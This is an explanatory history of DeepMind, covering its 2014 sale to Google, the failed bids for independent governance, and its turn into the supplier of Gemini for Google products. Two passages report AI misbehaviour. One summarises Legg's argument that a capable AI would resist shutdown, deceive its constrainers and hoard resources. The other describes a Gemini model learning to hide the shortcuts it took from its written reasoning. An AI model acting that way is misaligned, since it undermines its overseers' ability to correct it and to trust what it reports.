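# Google DeepMind: from independent AI lab to supplier of Google's AI products

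## Why DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its own AI research team in California, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models behind Google's AI products. Hassabis ran the lab from its founding until a reshuffle in August 2026. Engineers told Fortune (2026) they feared that losing him meant the long-standing separation between the lab and Google was breaking down, which Google disputes.

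DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 in return for money and computing power. They tried to write limits on Google's control into the deal.

### What the founders set out to build

DeepMind aimed from the start to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis first presented the company publicly in August 2010, in a talk at a futurist conference near San Francisco about how neuroscience could guide work on AGI. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for the Economist's 1843 magazine, Hodson dates the official founding to 15 November 2010 and describes the mission as to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

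Hassabis, a chess prodigy from north London, had programmed a best-selling video game as a teenager, run a game studio that closed in 2005, and taken a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he met Legg, a New Zealander whose doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was about mathematical models of an ideally intelligent agent. Suleyman, a friend of the Hassabis family, had no technical training. He had left Oxford at nineteen, co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and helped start a conflict-resolution consultancy.

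Legg had thought hardest about what could go wrong. A summary of Hassabis's biography on the blog tianpan.co (2026) traces the worry to the end of Legg's thesis. Even without malice, a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. For the same reason, it would tend to deceive people who tried to constrain it and to gather more resources than its task needs. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he said he did not know the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

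In the same interview, Legg partly explained why he helped start a company to build AGI despite believing this. He expected purely abstract work on AGI safety to be shaky, because nobody yet agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work. Hassabis hoped that a single group of excellent scientists would build AGI first and proceed carefully. He told a Stanford audience in 2026 that he would ideally have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived ten years later (McDowell, 2026). In this sense, DeepMind was an early safety-focused lab, one that gives making advanced AI safe as a main reason for its existence.

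### A lab with nothing to sell

Hassabis recalls pitching British venture capitalists a two-step business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "And people were quite confused," he said at Stanford. He most wanted Peter Thiel to invest. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who funded the 2010 conference, put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million, according to Hodson's figures.

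That money let a small team work on Atari games for a time. For months their program could not win a point at Pong. Hassabis remembers the founders taking no salary while the funds ran down, and wondering whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon whole games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Its only inputs were the pixels on the screen and the score. In December 2013 the team published results on seven games, using the same design for all of them. The program beat earlier methods on six and the best human expert scores on three.

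This was a real scientific result, but it brought in no revenue. By 2013 DeepMind employed about fifty researchers and wanted to raise $65 million. Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, had agreed to lead the round but then withdrew as lead investor. According to tianpan.co's summary, Suleyman turned to Horizons Ventures, which invests the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's money, and it put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million, and the round closed at a little over $25 million. DeepMind was a difficult investment for any venture fund, because such funds typically have about ten years to return their investors' money and DeepMind was proposing a research programme that might take decades, with no product on the way.

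### The argument for selling

Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, the biography of Hassabis, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, and also on critics such as Suleyman, who has since become estranged from him. Put together with what Hassabis has said elsewhere, the case for selling comes down to four premises:

1. Building AGI will take a very large amount of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.
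2. A founder who first had to build a company able to pay for that compute would spend most of a career doing it.
3. Google already had the compute, the money and the engineers.
4. Google would pay for research without insisting on products, and would accept conditions meant to keep the technology safe.

If all four hold, selling brings AGI closer and gives up little that the founders cared about.

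Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, seems to have personally made part of the case for a sale. He and Hassabis talked at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2013. "Why don't you take advantage of what I've already created?" Page asked, according to tianpan.co's account of the book. The argument suited Hassabis, who cared more about AGI than about owning a company. Fundraising was also taking time that he wanted to spend on science.

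In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said of the price, "We knew that in some ways we were sort of underselling." He said that what mattered to him "was not the money, it was the mission". He expected Google to speed up progress towards AGI, mostly because of its "enormous compute power", and said the importance of compute is clear today.

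Hassabis's reference to "today" suggests that hindsight may have shaped his account. Compute is now the largest cost of a frontier lab, a company that trains models at or near the best capability available, so in 2026 it is the obvious reason to give. In 2013, DeepMind's best result was a program that played Atari games. Hassabis was also speaking after his lab had become famous under Google and he had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Still, a less friendly witness gives his account some support. Suleyman, who handled much of the bargaining, later said he had refused to open with price. He first discussed research budgets, including how much compute, how many new staff and how much independence DeepMind would get. One would expect the founders to negotiate this way if they were selling mainly to gain resources.

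### The bidding

Mark Zuckerberg also wanted to buy DeepMind for Facebook, and Hassabis went to dinner at his house in Palo Alto to find out why. Hassabis turned the conversation from AI to virtual reality, augmented reality and 3D printing, and found Zuckerberg equally keen on all of them. Hassabis took this as a failed test, because he wanted a buyer who, as he later put it, "really understood why AI would be bigger" than those technologies.

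Hassabis says that Facebook offered more money, and Fortune repeats this. According to the book, as tianpan.co reports it, Facebook offered a lower price per share than Google but made up for it with large bonuses for the founders. If so, the founders turned down money for themselves, which fits the claim that they put the mission first, but it is not clear that shareholders as a group lost by the choice. The account of the dinner comes from Hassabis's recollection. At the time, people close to the talks told the technology news site The Information that Facebook had been in serious negotiations late in 2013. In the passage that TheDomains (2014) quoted, the site said it was unclear why the talks had failed.

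Musk tried to stop the sale to Google. He already held shares in DeepMind, and he had quarrelled with Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he told Hassabis. He began to raise money for a rival bid with Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner who sat on DeepMind's board, but they never submitted a written offer to the board. In 2015, Musk co-founded a competitor, OpenAI.

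Google's lead negotiator, Don Harrison, proposed valuing DeepMind at roughly $10 million for each of its thirty to forty core researchers, or $300 million to $400 million in total. Suleyman and Hassabis replied that this was nearly half of what the company was worth, and Facebook's interest strengthened their position. According to the book, they settled on $650 million. Google confirmed the purchase without giving a price, as *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) reported, and other published figures vary: ETCentric's *Deep Learning* relayed a figure of $400 million, The Information reported more than $500 million, and Hodson gives $600 million.

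### What Google agreed to

The founders set three conditions, and Google accepted them all:

- DeepMind would keep its headquarters in London and control its own research agenda.
- Nobody would put its technology to military use.
- An independent ethics and safety review board, with scientists, philosophers and other outside experts as members, would have authority over how DeepMind's technology could be used across the whole of Google.

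Google made a concession in letting DeepMind stay in London. Both Google and Facebook had wanted it to move to Silicon Valley, according to a Business Insider story carried by Pulse. The ethics board became public almost at once because two people familiar with the deal described it to The Information that same weekend. The fuller list of terms comes from later accounts.

A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the purchase. Senior London barristers had drafted it. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of a governing panel called the Ethics Board, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. Hodson's source considered this solid legal backing for DeepMind, not just a gesture.

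Few buyers would sign such an agreement. Google was paying hundreds of millions of dollars for a company without revenue, while accepting that it might not control the one invention that could be worth far more than the price. Page's sympathy probably helped. Hodson reports that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

Even on this favourable description, the protection had gaps. It covered only AGI, not anything DeepMind made on the way there, and somebody would have to decide when a system counted as AGI. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, which makes it less of an outside check than the condition suggests. The board could restrain Google, but the founders would be judging their own work. Nobody has published the agreement. DeepMind declined to answer Hodson's detailed questions about it, and said only that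 ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

### Whether DeepMind could have stayed independent

The weakest of the four premises is that DeepMind could not have supported itself within a reasonable time, though the failed $65 million round and the company's later losses both support it. In 2015, its second year under Google, DeepMind lost £54.3 million, according to the accounts that Pulse cites. Before the sale it had reportedly raised a little over $50 million in total. Investors who had been unwilling to provide $65 million would have been unlikely to cover losses of that size every year.

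The same accounts, however, give some reason to doubt the compute explanation. About £44.3 million of the 2015 figure went on payroll and related charges. Google may have supplied machines whose cost does not appear in the accounts, so this does not prove that compute was cheap. But the main expense recorded in those first years was staff, and a lab can choose how many people to hire.

Hodson rejects the claim that the founders had to sell. He writes that DeepMind had "plenty of cash on hand" and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. The first point is hard to reconcile with the book's description of a company in trouble, unless the two accounts measure the cash against different needs. Twenty-five million dollars is a lot for fifty people who need another year or two, but very little for a research programme lasting decades. The games plan looks doubtful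 given Hassabis's record. His studio, Elixir, had spent five years on its first big title, *Republic: The Revolution*, cut it down drastically and released it to lukewarm reviews. Running a second games company would also have been the kind of distraction that Page was offering to spare him.

Investors also did not formally force the founders to sell. A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that the founders had always held a majority on the board. The backers most worried about AI could not have blocked a sale either. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had joined only the second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

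The best evidence that DeepMind did not have to sell is that OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, later raised enough to train frontier models without selling themselves outright to a larger company. This was hard, and it may not have been possible in 2013. Both companies raised their largest sums after AI had produced results that investors could understand and, eventually, products that customers would pay for. DeepMind did much to bring that about while owned by Google. In the Fortune interview, Hassabis called the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, the starting gun for the modern AI era, and said that OpenAI's founders had watched the match and wanted a part of it. Musk's bid might have been a fairer test of DeepMind's options, but he never showed that he had the money, and Thiel's firm had already lost interest.

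Hassabis supported the sale because he thought Google would get him to AGI sooner. DeepMind could probably have continued as a small independent lab for a few more years, raising money in difficult rounds and hoping that a research result would change investors' minds, and Hassabis had the votes to try it.

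## The attempt to give DeepMind independent governance, 2015 to 2021

When the sale closed, Google became DeepMind's only shareholder and Hassabis lost those votes. Under British company law, a majority of shareholders can remove a company's directors and appoint others. The contract signed before the sale covered only AGI, which did not exist. All of DeepMind's assets, from its code to its employment contracts, belonged to the company Google now owned.

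*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Between 2015 and 2021, he and his co-founders tried to win back some of that independence. Independence meant something different in each of their proposals, which are easiest to compare by asking who would have prevailed if DeepMind and Google had disagreed about what to do with a powerful system.

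### The board that met at SpaceX

The ethics and safety board that Google had promised first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Three people familiar with the meeting described it to Metz and colleagues. According to Mallaby, the board never met again.

Musk was an awkward participant in DeepMind's ethics board, because he came to it about seven weeks after Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent him a plan for a competing lab. On 25 May 2015 Altman had written to him that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied within two hours that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through a lawsuit, and *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces it. Altman sent the fuller plan on 24 June. A foundation would own the new lab's technology, and five people,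 including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it where the right use was not obvious. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The lab was founded in December as OpenAI.

These dates make it hard to attribute OpenAI's founding to the SpaceX meeting. They also complicate the account by Metz and colleagues, which begins with Musk's quarrel with Page at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Altman had already proposed the lab by then. (Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013.) The SpaceX meeting may have strengthened Musk's view that he could not influence DeepMind, but he was already looking for alternatives.

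Musk's objection to DeepMind was partly about governance. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman had already proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Both labs were trying to solve the same governance problem in much the same way.

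DeepMind's governance arrangement may have survived on paper. In 2019, Hodson's sources still described an Ethics Board with legal control over AGI. If this was the body that met at SpaceX, nobody was exercising its rights.

### Four ideas of independence

Google reorganised itself in 2015 under a new holding company, Alphabet, which owned Google and a set of semi-independent companies called "bets". This suggested that DeepMind could become a bet too, through a spin-out that would make it a separate company with its own board. The proposed board, known as 3-3-3, had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the DeepMind and Alphabet members voted against each other, either side would have needed two of the independents to reach a majority of five. But Alphabet would still have owned the company, and could have replaced a board it disliked unless it also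 signed away some of its rights as a shareholder.

The founders' more radical idea was to make DeepMind a "global interest company". They wanted to set it up as a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that charities and clubs often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails. DeepMind would have paid no dividends, and a charter would have bound it to its purpose. Nobody could have bought control of it, and Google would have had only the rights to its technology that the charter or a contract granted.

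Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, favoured splitting DeepMind's research from its applied work. Google could then have kept control of the work its products relied on while giving the researchers more freedom. The two would have been hard to separate, because a research result can become the basis of a product within a month. Control would have depended on who classified each system, and a company paying for both kinds of work would expect to make that decision.

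| Proposal | Who would have had the last word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board | Its members over AGI, Google over everything else | Met once, in August 2015 |
| Alphabet bet with a 3-3-3 board | The independent directors, if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed | Pichai refused |
| Global interest company | DeepMind's own board, within a charter | Never created |
| Research split from applied work | Google, at least over applied work | No agreement |

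### The talks

Mallaby's book is the main source for the terms, sums of money and dates up to 2018, and the Wall Street Journal is the source for how the talks ended.

In Mallaby's account, the two sides had a term sheet for a spin-out in 2016, an outline of the deal that would normally be mostly non-binding. Pichai then refused to let DeepMind go. The founders responded with a plan to leave Google using $5 billion from investors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on an interview with Mallaby, adds that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to push Google into releasing the lab, under the code name Project Mario.

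By Hodson's figures, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, a rate at which $5 billion would have lasted more than a decade. But its losses were growing. In 2019 its pre-tax loss was £477 million, or about $660 million, according to a passage from the Journal quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google DeepMind* (2021), and at that rate the money would have lasted seven and a half years. Both estimates are generous, because they assume that compute would have cost an independent lab no more than it cost a Google subsidiary. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. An independent DeepMind would have started with far more money than OpenAI had then, but would eventually have had the same problem.

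In June 2017 the founders told DeepMind's staff about their plans for independence, although they had no final agreement with Google. A new term sheet in 2018 included $15 billion of funding over ten years. At $1.5 billion a year, this was more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019, so the lab could have grown a good deal without selling anything. But it would still have depended on whoever provided the money, whatever its charter said. The deal collapsed in April 2021.

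The Journal dates the end of the talks to three years later. Its reporter Parmy Olson wrote in May 2021 that DeepMind had told staff in late April that the talks were over. The Verge summarised her story in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). According to Olson, the founders had suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit, and Google had answered that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. She also reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would now oversee DeepMind's work.

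Both accounts can be right. The deal involving serious money seems to have ended in 2018, while some discussion of legal structure continued until 2021. If the lawyers and bankers began their three years of work in 2015, that work fits the earlier date better. Mallaby emphasizes the founders' readiness to leave, while the Journal focuses on DeepMind asking its parent for autonomy and being turned down. DeepMind's statement to The Verge was milder than either account. It said the company had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group", which excludes a plan to leave the group.

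### How an independent DeepMind was to earn money

The founders had two businesses in mind, health services and financial trading.

Suleyman set up DeepMind Health in February 2016. Its main product was to be Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. DeepMind would earn a fee that depended on performance. By the end of 2017 he had signed agreements with four large hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). By then the British information commissioner had also found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data.

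On 8 November 2018 Google reported that it had created its own health division, and five days later it was announced that DeepMind Health would become part of it. Hodson learned from freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind defended the move by saying that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. Employees in the health team were angry, and people close to the team expected more of them to leave.

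Even without the takeover, the health business would have had to grow a great deal to fund the lab. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, and fees from four hospitals could have covered little of that. Its only substantial customer was its owner, Alphabet, whose other companies it billed £54 million that year for services such as making data centres more efficient.

The trading team was a secret group of about 20 people, according to Mallaby. Trading suited DeepMind in some ways. The lab's methods worked best where a program had a clear score to improve, and profit is a clear score. Trading also needs no sales force or hospital contracts. But the team never became a source of income that could support the lab, and it is hard to see how it could have paid for an exit. The founders needed income of their own to leave, but trading requires capital, and while Google owned DeepMind, any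 capital the lab put in and any profit it made would have been Google's.

### Why Google refused

In Mallaby's account, Google had two main reasons for opposing independent governance for DeepMind. AI was central to Google's products, so it could not let go of its best AI lab, and it expected outside directors to serve their own interests.

The first reason is strong because the founders were asking Google to give up control of DeepMind after covering its losses for years. Some versions of the proposal would also have let other people decide whether Google could use the results. Alphabet's board would have had a hard time explaining such an agreement to shareholders.

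To support its second reason, Google pointed to the Independent Review Panel that Suleyman had created to oversee DeepMind Health, with senior figures from British health care and technology as members. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked whether members could have the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought it was more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

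The panel doesn't support Google's argument very well. Its members could criticise DeepMind in public but could not vote on anything, whereas directors can vote and are legally obliged to act in the company's interest and avoid conflicts with their own. If the panel was a nuisance, that was partly because its members could criticise without bearing any responsibility. Musk, who sat on the ethics board while planning a rival, is a much better example for Google. Hoffman, who was to help pay for the exit, was on OpenAI's board by 2018. Because the field was so small, people who understood the technology well enough to oversee it often had a stake in it.

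The Bracken episode is more awkward for the founders because, if the account is accurate, Suleyman wanted outsiders to have power over Google but refused to give them the same kind of power over his own unit.

The founders' principle was that no single company should control AGI. But a global interest company is also a single company, so moving control from Google to DeepMind would not by itself have spread that control more widely. Some rivals were as worried about Hassabis as about Page. In September 2017, OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but that the structure he wanted for OpenAI would let Musk himself become a dictator. The value of DeepMind's plan would have depended on who appointed the directors and who could enforce the charter.

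Google owned DeepMind, so it did not have to win this argument. The founders could threaten to leave and take people with them, and the threat had some force because many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google. But they would have had to start again without DeepMind's code, and they could have lost some of their money from the sale if they left before a set date. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed that date back by two years. Brockman and Sutskever saw another weakness in this kind of leverage. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they thought that once a lab was on track to AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual".

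### Hassabis's verdict on boards

Hassabis has since concluded that "trustless" structures fail and that influence from the inside works better. Such structures, like a board with a carefully balanced vote, are designed to hold even when the parties do not trust each other. His view makes some sense, because nobody drafting a charter in 2016 could have foreseen the decisions an AI lab would face ten years later, while someone the owner trusts can take part in each decision as it comes up.

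His own experience supports the view less than he seems to think. The negotiations between 2016 and 2021 ended with Google declining to create an independent board. This shows that an owner will not readily give up control of something valuable, but it is very little evidence of how the board would have behaved. The ethics board is better evidence for him, since Google agreed to it in writing and it still failed. But it met only once, with a future competitor present, so it was a poor test of the idea.

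The best evidence for his view comes from OpenAI, whose board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Investors objected, and employees threatened to follow Altman out. The board reversed its decision after five days. Its legal power was not enough, because other people could take away the company's money and staff.

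Later testimony suggests that OpenAI's internal checks were fragile too. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit founding, but a jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

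OpenAI's crisis shows that a board is weak against a popular chief executive. A 3-3-3 board that tried to dismiss Hassabis would probably have met the same kind of revolt, given how loyal his staff were. But the founders wanted the board mainly as a check on Google, and in a dispute with Google the staff would more likely have taken the board's side. OpenAI's crisis is much less informative about that situation, where the chief executive and staff support the board against an owner. The board's weak point would then have been money. A global interest company would have had no shareholders to put pressure on its directors, but anyone supplying $5 billion would have wanted some say in return.

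Influence from the inside has its own weakness, since it lasts only as long as the insider stays and the owner listens. It can also exist alongside a board. Hassabis still supports formal oversight, and in July 2026 he called for the creation of an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Such a body could cover Google's competitors as well as Google, so Google would have less reason to refuse it than it had to refuse a board for DeepMind alone.

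## How DeepMind became the supplier of Google's AI products

When the governance talks ended in 2021, Google still owned DeepMind, whose founders had wanted to separate it from Google. Two years later, Google put the founders in charge of the models its products run on. Staff and management disagree about how far this turned the lab into a product division. An outsider can check who sets the lab's goals, who allocates its compute, who runs it and whom they report to, what it ships, and where its income comes from. Comparing these over time requires three periods, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over from Hassabis in August 2026.

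| | DeepMind, to April 2023 | Google DeepMind, to August 2026 | Google DeepMind, since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The founders' own research agenda | Gemini first, as agreed with Pichai | Gemini first, under Pichai |
| Compute | From Google, which also supplied Google Brain | From Google, pooled for one frontier project | From Google, with no reported change |
| Head | Hassabis, chief executive of a subsidiary | Hassabis, chief executive of a Google unit | Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president reporting to Pichai |
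| Output | Papers, scientific tools, services to Alphabet companies | Gemini models and, from late 2024, the Gemini app | Gemini models and the Gemini app |
| Income | Fees from Alphabet companies | Fees from Alphabet companies, in accounts up to 2024 | No accounts yet |

Income changed least. The lab lived on Alphabet's money long before it made Alphabet's products.

### A company with one customer

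DeepMind made its first profit in 2020. Turnover rose from £265.5 million in 2019 to £826.2 million, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. Expenses changed little by comparison, so almost all of the improvement came from higher revenue, all of it paid by Alphabet companies. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) reports that a source told CNBC they suspected "creative accounting". Because Alphabet owned both DeepMind and its customers, it could raise the prices they paid until DeepMind showed a profit. DeepMind did not comment.

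| Year | Turnover (£m) | Expenses (£m) | Profit or loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 265 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 174 |

The later figures suggest a more mundane explanation, a cost-plus arrangement in which the group pays the lab's costs and adds a percentage. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the British company does research and development for other Alphabet companies under service agreements, and its fees include a margin. Its turnover therefore tends to follow its costs. In 2022 expenses fell by £244 million and turnover by £284 million. A company selling to outside customers would not normally lose a fifth of its income because it spent less. In 2023 expenses rose by £381 million and turnover by £446 million.

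The prices are probably not arbitrary, because tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and the auditors reviewed DeepMind's policy on this. But the turnover measures how much research Alphabet chose to fund. It doesn't show that anyone outside Alphabet would have bought the work, or that the lab could have covered its costs after a spin-out.

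Most of the other numbers also reflect transactions within Alphabet. Other Alphabet companies employ the lab's staff and charge it for them, and its expenses fell in 2024 because these charges fell. Alphabet waived a debt of £1.1 billion in 2019. Even after five profitable years, the lab had accumulated losses of £559 million, and its directors relied on a written promise of support from Google. The lab paid a £175 million dividend in 2023, which moved money from one part of Alphabet to another.

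The lab's change of purpose appears in the filings only in the mission statement. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, the mission is still to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), it is to build AI responsibly and "improve billions of people's lives". The 2024 document also describes the merger with Google Brain as having "no impact on the operations of the company". That is true of the legal entity, which continued to bill its parent as before. None of the three founders was a director of that entity in either year.

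### Why Google merged its two labs

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Until then, a separate division had handled DeepMind's applied work for Google, while the main lab worked on AGI. Google Brain had its own researchers and large models.

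Pichai announced the merger on 20 April 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist. Pichai also announced the unit's first big joint project, a series of multimodal models, which can handle images and sound as well as text, that became Gemini. DeepMind's founders had bargained in 2014 for control of their own research agenda, but Google's chief executive set the new unit's main goal in the announcement that created it.

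Hassabis later gave Fortune a practical reason for the merger, saying that having two groups was "getting complicated" and that even Google did not have enough compute for "two frontier projects under one house". The founders had joined Google to get compute, but nine years later a shortage of compute inside Google was the reason their lab could no longer stay separate.

The explanation is plausible, since the cost of training a leading model had risen very fast, but it explains less than Hassabis claims. A shortage of compute was a reason for Google to run a single frontier project, but Google could have given that project to Google Brain and left DeepMind as a smaller research lab. DeepMind would then have kept its agenda but lost its place at the frontier. Hassabis probably wouldn't have accepted that, because he wanted to be first to AGI. Since he wanted to build the largest models, he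 had to build them for Google, which owned the computers needed to train them.

In October 2024, Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind. Until then, the unit had supplied models for other divisions to turn into products. Now it also ran a consumer product, and had to consider how many people used the app and how it compared with ChatGPT.

### The "engine room"

Hassabis describes Google DeepMind as the "engine room" of Google and compares it to a nuclear power plant plugged into the rest of the company. Filling that role meant rebuilding much of Google's infrastructure so that new models could quickly reach Search, YouTube and Chrome, work that he said took a year to eighteen months. He told Fortune he was proud of "getting the shipping culture going".

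Hassabis was blunter on a podcast in April 2026, where he said the organisation had needed to be scrappier and "ship things really quickly", and that he spoke to Pichai every day, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). "Startup roots" is an odd description of this, since DeepMind had nothing to ship when it was a startup. Google DeepMind was instead adopting the pace of startups that have customers.

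It worked for a while. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed its rivals and prompted OpenAI to declare a code red of its own. The Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. By August 2026 it had more than 950 million, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, messages from Pichai and Hassabis to staff that Google published.

The user numbers are good evidence that the lab now serves Google's products, but they don't show how good its models are. The app gained about 200 million users during months when Google's models fell well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns the Android operating system and can put Gemini in front of people who never compare benchmarks. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best models is close to existential for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do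 very well without being at the frontier. A supplier inside such a company is safer than an independent lab with the same models, but it has less say because the company can prosper without its best work.

### Publishing and safety reports

DeepMind had built its reputation by publishing its research. It gave away AlphaFold's predictions for 200 million proteins. In 2017, Google Brain published the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models, which OpenAI then used to build ChatGPT. A lab that supplies products can, by publishing a paper, give a rival something its company might have sold.

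In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic would wait six months, and researchers had to convince more colleagues before they could publish anything. Google DeepMind replied that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. Both statements can be true, since papers can still come out after the delay. But models go out of date in about six months, so the delay makes the papers much less useful to competitors, which was presumably the intention.

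A dispute about safety documents began the same spring. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google said the release was experimental and the card would follow. It published a short one on 16 April, which several outside researchers thought had too little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

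The weakest part of Google's defence is its description of the model as "experimental". The label describes how finished Google thought the model was, but the public could use it either way, and test results are published so that outsiders can judge the risk while it matters. But a late document does not show that the tests were late or bad. The episode is consistent with a lab that was under pressure to release products and fell behind on documenting them.

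The record since then is mixed. In October 2026, on the day it released Gemini 4 Argon more widely, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which disclosed an embarrassing mistake. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had mostly taught the model not to mention shortcuts. Other labs can use that result, and it does Google no commercial good. But Google still decides which of its mistakes to disclose, and no outside body could have made it publish this one.

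### Falling behind in 2026

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and according to Nolan it had missed three by August. Meanwhile, it released several models in its smaller, cheaper Flash line.

Three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding in the summer of 2025. One said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on coding and on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in both areas. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that Google's models were about six months behind the frontier in coding.

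If the engineer is right, DeepMind underestimated coding partly because of its role in supplying Google's products. A lab that works for a search company will tend to worry about what threatens search, and in 2025 that was chat. Coding looked like a market for programmers until it turned out to be the basis of general-purpose agents. Anthropic had no search business to defend, although an independent lab can also underestimate coding. This explanation comes from a few anonymous staff looking back.

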